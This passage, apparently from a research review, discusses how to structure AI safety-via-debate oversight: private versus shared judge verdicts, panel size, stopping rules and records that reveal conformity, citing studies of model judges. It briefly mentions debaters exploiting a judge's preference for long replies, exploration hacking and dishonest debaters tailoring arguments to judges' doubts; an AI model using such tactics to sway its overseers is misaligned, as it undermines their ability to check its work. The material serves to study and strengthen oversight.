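Self-play with one model resembles a complete network because every result changes the same model. A designer could instead train several critics separately and occasionally let them face one another's opponents or learn from one another's successful objections. None of the experiments above compares this with ordinary self-play, so a Zollman effect in debate training remains a hypothesis.

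The effect would probably be weaker than in the example. A model rarely abandons an argument completely after one bad batch, and it may try the argument again by chance. For a similar reason, Kummerfeld and Zollman's adventurous scientists did better with more links. Designers can also reduce the noise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked the judge for eight verdicts on each debate and used the average as the reward.

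Separate training would help less against exploration hacking, because critics that start from the same model may all avoid the same arguments. It also would not correct a judge's consistent preference for long or emphatic replies. Each critic could discover that preference independently, and sharing their most successful objections would then spread replies that exploit it.

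## Who should see whose judgments in an oversight debate?

An objection that exploits a judge's preference for long replies will work on every judge who shares that preference, so adding judges doesn't solve the problem. If the judges also read one another's verdicts, one judge's mistake can spread to the rest. A designer therefore has to decide what the debaters and judges may read, and when. The table lists six choices, the option the evidence best supports for each, and the source of that evidence.

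| Choice | Option the evidence favours | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | Debaters answer separately and speak at the same time in each round | Oversight debates for speaking order; inference for separate answers |
| Debaters' models | The critic that is best at spotting errors, whatever its family | Oversight debates for the critic's skill; other settings for its family |
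| Exchange | Debaters read each other; judges record a verdict before they read any other judge's | Mostly other settings |
| Number of judges | A few people, weighted by confidence, or the best single model | One study of oversight debate; several of other panels |
| Stopping | After one critique, or after a reply if the judge is weak | Oversight debates |
| Minorities | Record the dissent and never force agreement | One study of oversight debate |

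### A panel of nine judges

Suppose nine judges read a debate between two answers, and each judge is right 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least five are right is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

This comes to 90 percent. Now suppose the judges announce their verdicts in turn, and the last six follow the majority of the first three. The panel is then only as accurate as three judges, so its verdict is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78 percent of the time. It looks more reliable than it is, because at least eight of the nine judges always agree. Nine independent judges would agree that strongly only about 20 percent of the time.

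Finally, suppose the judges never communicate, but in a tenth of cases one argument misleads them all. The majority is then right 0.9 × 90 = 81 percent of the time, and adding judges cannot raise this above 90 percent. Keeping verdicts private prevents the judges from following one another, but does not protect against a misleading argument that they all read.

Real panels of models are much less accurate than panels of independent judges would be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94 percent. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member. By the formula for effective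 voters, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 of an effective voter. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the accuracy gap.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a unanimous verdict from ten model judges was worth only about 3.5 independent votes. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

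Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people were divided on many items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges also read no debate. A good critic could make judges' errors less alike by pointing out a flaw that most had missed, while a misleading critic could make those errors more alike.

### What the debaters read

If the debaters take turns within a round, the second speaker can tailor its speech to the first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that this order significantly favoured the second speaker. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters speak simultaneously in each round. This delays each reply by one round, which seems a small drawback.

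It is less clear whether a critic should solve the problem itself before reading the proposer's solution. Doing so would show whether the two really disagree, and might keep the critic from adopting the proposer's approach. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with visual puzzles, most errors came from adopting the proposer's framing of the puzzle. But a second answer doesn't replace criticism. On programming problems, giving the judge two proposers who each defended a solution still worked less well than debate. None of these experiments tested separate answers directly, so the case for them rests on the general argument about correlated errors.

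Using different models for the two debaters should help when one model misses its own mistakes, but copies of a model don't always miss the same things. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that only 52.2 percent of the defects reported in two reviews by the same model appeared in both. Debate also helped in three of Elasky and colleagues' pairings even though the proposer and critic were copies of one model. A designer can test, on problems with known answers, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. These tests are a better guide than which company made the critic.

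Using different models as debaters also creates a risk of favouritism. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. This bias should help two copies of one model about equally, but if the debaters come from different families, it could tilt the verdict towards the one that resembles the judge. Taking the judge from a third family would be safer, though this is an inference, because the judges in the study scored answers rather than debates.

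### Verdicts before discussion

Judges should record a verdict before they learn what other judges think. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open models whether pieces of text were harmful, first alone and then after a message in which six simulated peers all gave the wrong answer. All six models called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged alone and unsafe after reading the message.

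| What the models read before judging harmless text | Average model's false alarms | Panel's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who all call it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting reduced false alarms when the models' errors were moderate, but made false alarms universal when the typical model was usually wrong. The models were small by current standards (7 to 32 billion parameters) and much easier to push towards "unsafe" than towards "safe". A panel that chooses between two debaters may not be so lopsided. Numerical scores can also influence judges, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores make a model's evaluation less independent.

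Discussion can strengthen biases that the judges already have. *Judging with Many Minds* had a judge compare two answers and then debate its verdict with a critic. It measured position bias by swapping the answers and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. A 32-billion-parameter judge was consistent in 77 percent of cases before the discussion. With GPT-4o-mini as critic, this fell to 62 percent after one round and was 64 percent after three. With Llama 3.3 70B as critic, it fell only to 75 percent. Biases towards longer answers and majority opinions also grew.

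The same study tested a setup in which several models judged independently and another model read their judgments and wrote its own. This reduced bias compared with a single judge. When the last model instead picked the best of the judgments, bias stayed about the same.

Carro and colleagues directly compared voting with discussion among judges in an oversight debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and recorded their verdicts. They then voted, discussed the case without having to agree, or discussed it until they agreed. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and half the panels had a majority with the false belief. This design made accuracy near 50 percent almost inevitable, so the differences between methods are more useful than the overall level. Accuracy was 53.8 percent with voting, 50.0 percent with discussion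 that didn't require agreement, and 44.0 percent with forced consensus, which was significantly below the other methods. The drop under forced consensus came mainly from panels that started with a majority holding the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

### What isolated judges can miss

Isolation also keeps a judge from learning that a persuasive argument has been refuted. The opposing debater should supply the refutation, but it may miss the same flaw. Suppose neither debater mentions a subtle flaw in an argument, and each of nine judges has a 20 percent chance of noticing it. At least one judge notices in 87 percent of cases, but a majority does so in only 2 percent. If the judges only vote, they will almost always reject the objection that should have decided the case. If the judge who found the flaw can explain it and the others can check it, the panel could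 be right up to 87 percent of the time.

The best evidence for this concern comes from finding mistakes in long mathematical solutions. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), model jurors listed faulty steps independently and then discussed them. A moderator that never saw the problem or the solution chose who spoke next and wrote up the result. The juries were scored on a combination of the share of faulty steps they found and the share of sound steps they did not flag. Two juries of open models scored 80.2 and 80.8, which was 10.8 and 15.4 points above their best members. Across the juries tested, a majority vote scored roughly 9 to 26 points less than discussion, because jurors often found different faults and few faults had majority support.

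Most of the improvement came from pooling the lists. Counting every step that any juror had flagged did better than discussion in two of six juries and worse in four. Wang and colleagues had their jurors commit to a list before reading anyone else's, so the results don't support open discussion from the start. These results suggest judges should share the specific flaws they have found, while Hu and Qu's suggest they shouldn't share a tally of verdicts.

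*You All Need to Hear This* (2026) adds a reason to let both sides of a jury speak. In its model, each juror holds some of the evidence, and jurors in the minority have a motive to disclose theirs. Their disclosures can turn the vote against the answer with more evidence behind it. The remaining supporters of that answer are then in the minority, so they disclose their own evidence and win the vote back. But if the first disclosures leave that answer with no supporters, the discussion ends with the wrong verdict. A panel that votes again as soon as the minority has spoken may therefore decide before the other side has disclosed its evidence.

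A designer could combine these ideas in four steps:

1. The judges read the debate and record their verdicts, confidence and objections privately.
2. The system passes each distinct objection to the debaters once, without saying which judge raised it or how many agreed.
3. Both debaters reply to the objections.
4. The judges read the replies and record a second verdict, again privately.

Listing each objection only once matters because some models give up right answers after reading a bare claim repeated several times. The procedure as a whole is inferred from separate findings and would need testing against a plain vote. The list could also make dishonest debaters more persuasive by showing them which of the judges' doubts to answer.

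### One judge or several

The gain from using a panel of human judges depends on how the panel combines their verdicts. Carro and colleagues report that group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it under majority voting, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent under confidence-weighted voting. Most of these gains came from the debate itself. Individual judges in the pooled data were right about 61 percent of the time after the debate, so majority voting added little more than a percentage point to their accuracy, and confidence-weighted voting added about four.

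Discussion among two to four people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent among people who discussed the case with two AI models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. People who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, so a designer could send less confident verdicts for further checking.

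Adding more model judges helps less. Going from three to seven judges did not significantly improve accuracy under any of Carro and colleagues' methods. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that the best panel of three small models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, and that debate among judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. But their judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a solution matched it, so they had little to learn from discussion.

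A panel is more worthwhile when the judges have to find flaws and no single model is clearly the best at finding them. In Wang and colleagues' test, three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, 13 points above the best individual copy. A single pass by Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, scored 73.7 and cost about six times as much. But GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and adding four other models raised this only to 84.4. In most panels, three judges did nearly as well as five.

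Averaging repeated verdicts from one judge, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did, is an alternative that uses fewer resources, but it can't correct a bias that affects every verdict.

### When to stop

Once the judge has read a good critique, further speeches rarely change the verdict. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later replies in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a reply is worth adding in training if the judge is weak. Both results come from oversight debates, but the savings from early stopping in multi-agent debate also suggest that later exchanges often add little. All of these tasks had answers that a program could check, so a dispute about a research plan might need more exchanges.

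Agreement among the judges is a poor reason to stop the debate, because they may have agreed by following one another. Wang and colleagues' moderator could also stop when a full round had produced no new substantive argument, which is a better rule. Even then, the moderator should first check that each specific objection has received an answer.

### A minority that doesn't give way

With independent judges, the size of the majority shows how much trust the verdict deserves. If two answers are equally likely beforehand and each judge is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are

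(p / (1 − p))^d

where d is the majority's lead in votes. For judges who are right 70 percent of the time, a six-to-three verdict is right about 93 percent of the time, but a five-to-four verdict is right only 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge. A narrow split is therefore a good reason to ask for a stronger check. It isn't a reason to side with the minority, which is still more likely to be wrong.

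Discussion doesn't reliably lead judges to keep correct minority answers and abandon wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8 percent of the time, even though they had been more confident than judges in a wrong minority, who adopted the correct answer only 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, 11.1 percent of correct dissenters gave up their answer, while 27.8 percent of wrong dissenters adopted the correct one. Discussion raised these mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

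This is the strongest evidence for letting different models deliberate, but the mixed judges also had different personas, and Carro and colleagues did not test whether a vote among them would have done as well. The difference between correct and wrong dissenters in the panels of three could be due to chance.

Adding a second dissenter may not help the first resist the majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters followed a wrong majority 10.4 percent of the time when they had no ally and 13.5 percent when they had one, though larger models resisted more with each ally. Removing the pressure to agree is safer. When Carro and colleagues required consensus, 53.8 percent of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 25.1 percent when consensus wasn't required.

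The final record should include the minority's verdict and reasons, so that someone can check any step, quotation or calculation a dissenter points to, whatever the vote was. If a dissenter offers only a different impression, the size of the majority is probably the better guide.

### Records that reveal premature convergence

A final tally can't show whether the judges reached the same conclusion separately or followed one another. A designer needs several other records:

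- **First verdicts.** Each judge's verdict and confidence before any exchange show how much agreement the discussion added. In the example where six judges follow three, the final vote is always lopsided, but private first verdicts would usually be split.
- **Changes of mind.** The record should show who changed, in which direction, and after reading what. Some judges should also reconsider without reading anything new, because models change many answers merely when someone asks again.
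- **The fate of correct minorities.** On test questions with known answers, the designer can compare how often correct dissenters give way with how often wrong ones correct themselves. If correct dissenters give way more often, discussion is destroying useful disagreement.
- **Objections.** A list of the objections raised, answered and dropped shows whether the panel stopped while a specific criticism was still open.

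Studies that measure lost diversity should also report accuracy, because a group can lose much of its diversity and still become more accurate. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* reports that when the most competent agents had the most influence, groups kept 42 percent of their initial diversity and became more accurate. When the least competent agents had the most influence, groups kept 15 percent and became less accurate.

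None of these records would reveal an argument that fools every judge from the start, because the first verdicts would already be unanimous. In the nine-judge example where this happens in a tenth of cases, the judges are unanimous about 14 percent of the time, and 73 percent of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. That percentage would be much lower with better judges, since they would also often agree when they were right. To find such arguments, a designer would have to mix questions with known answers into the judges' work and examine the ones every judge gets wrong.
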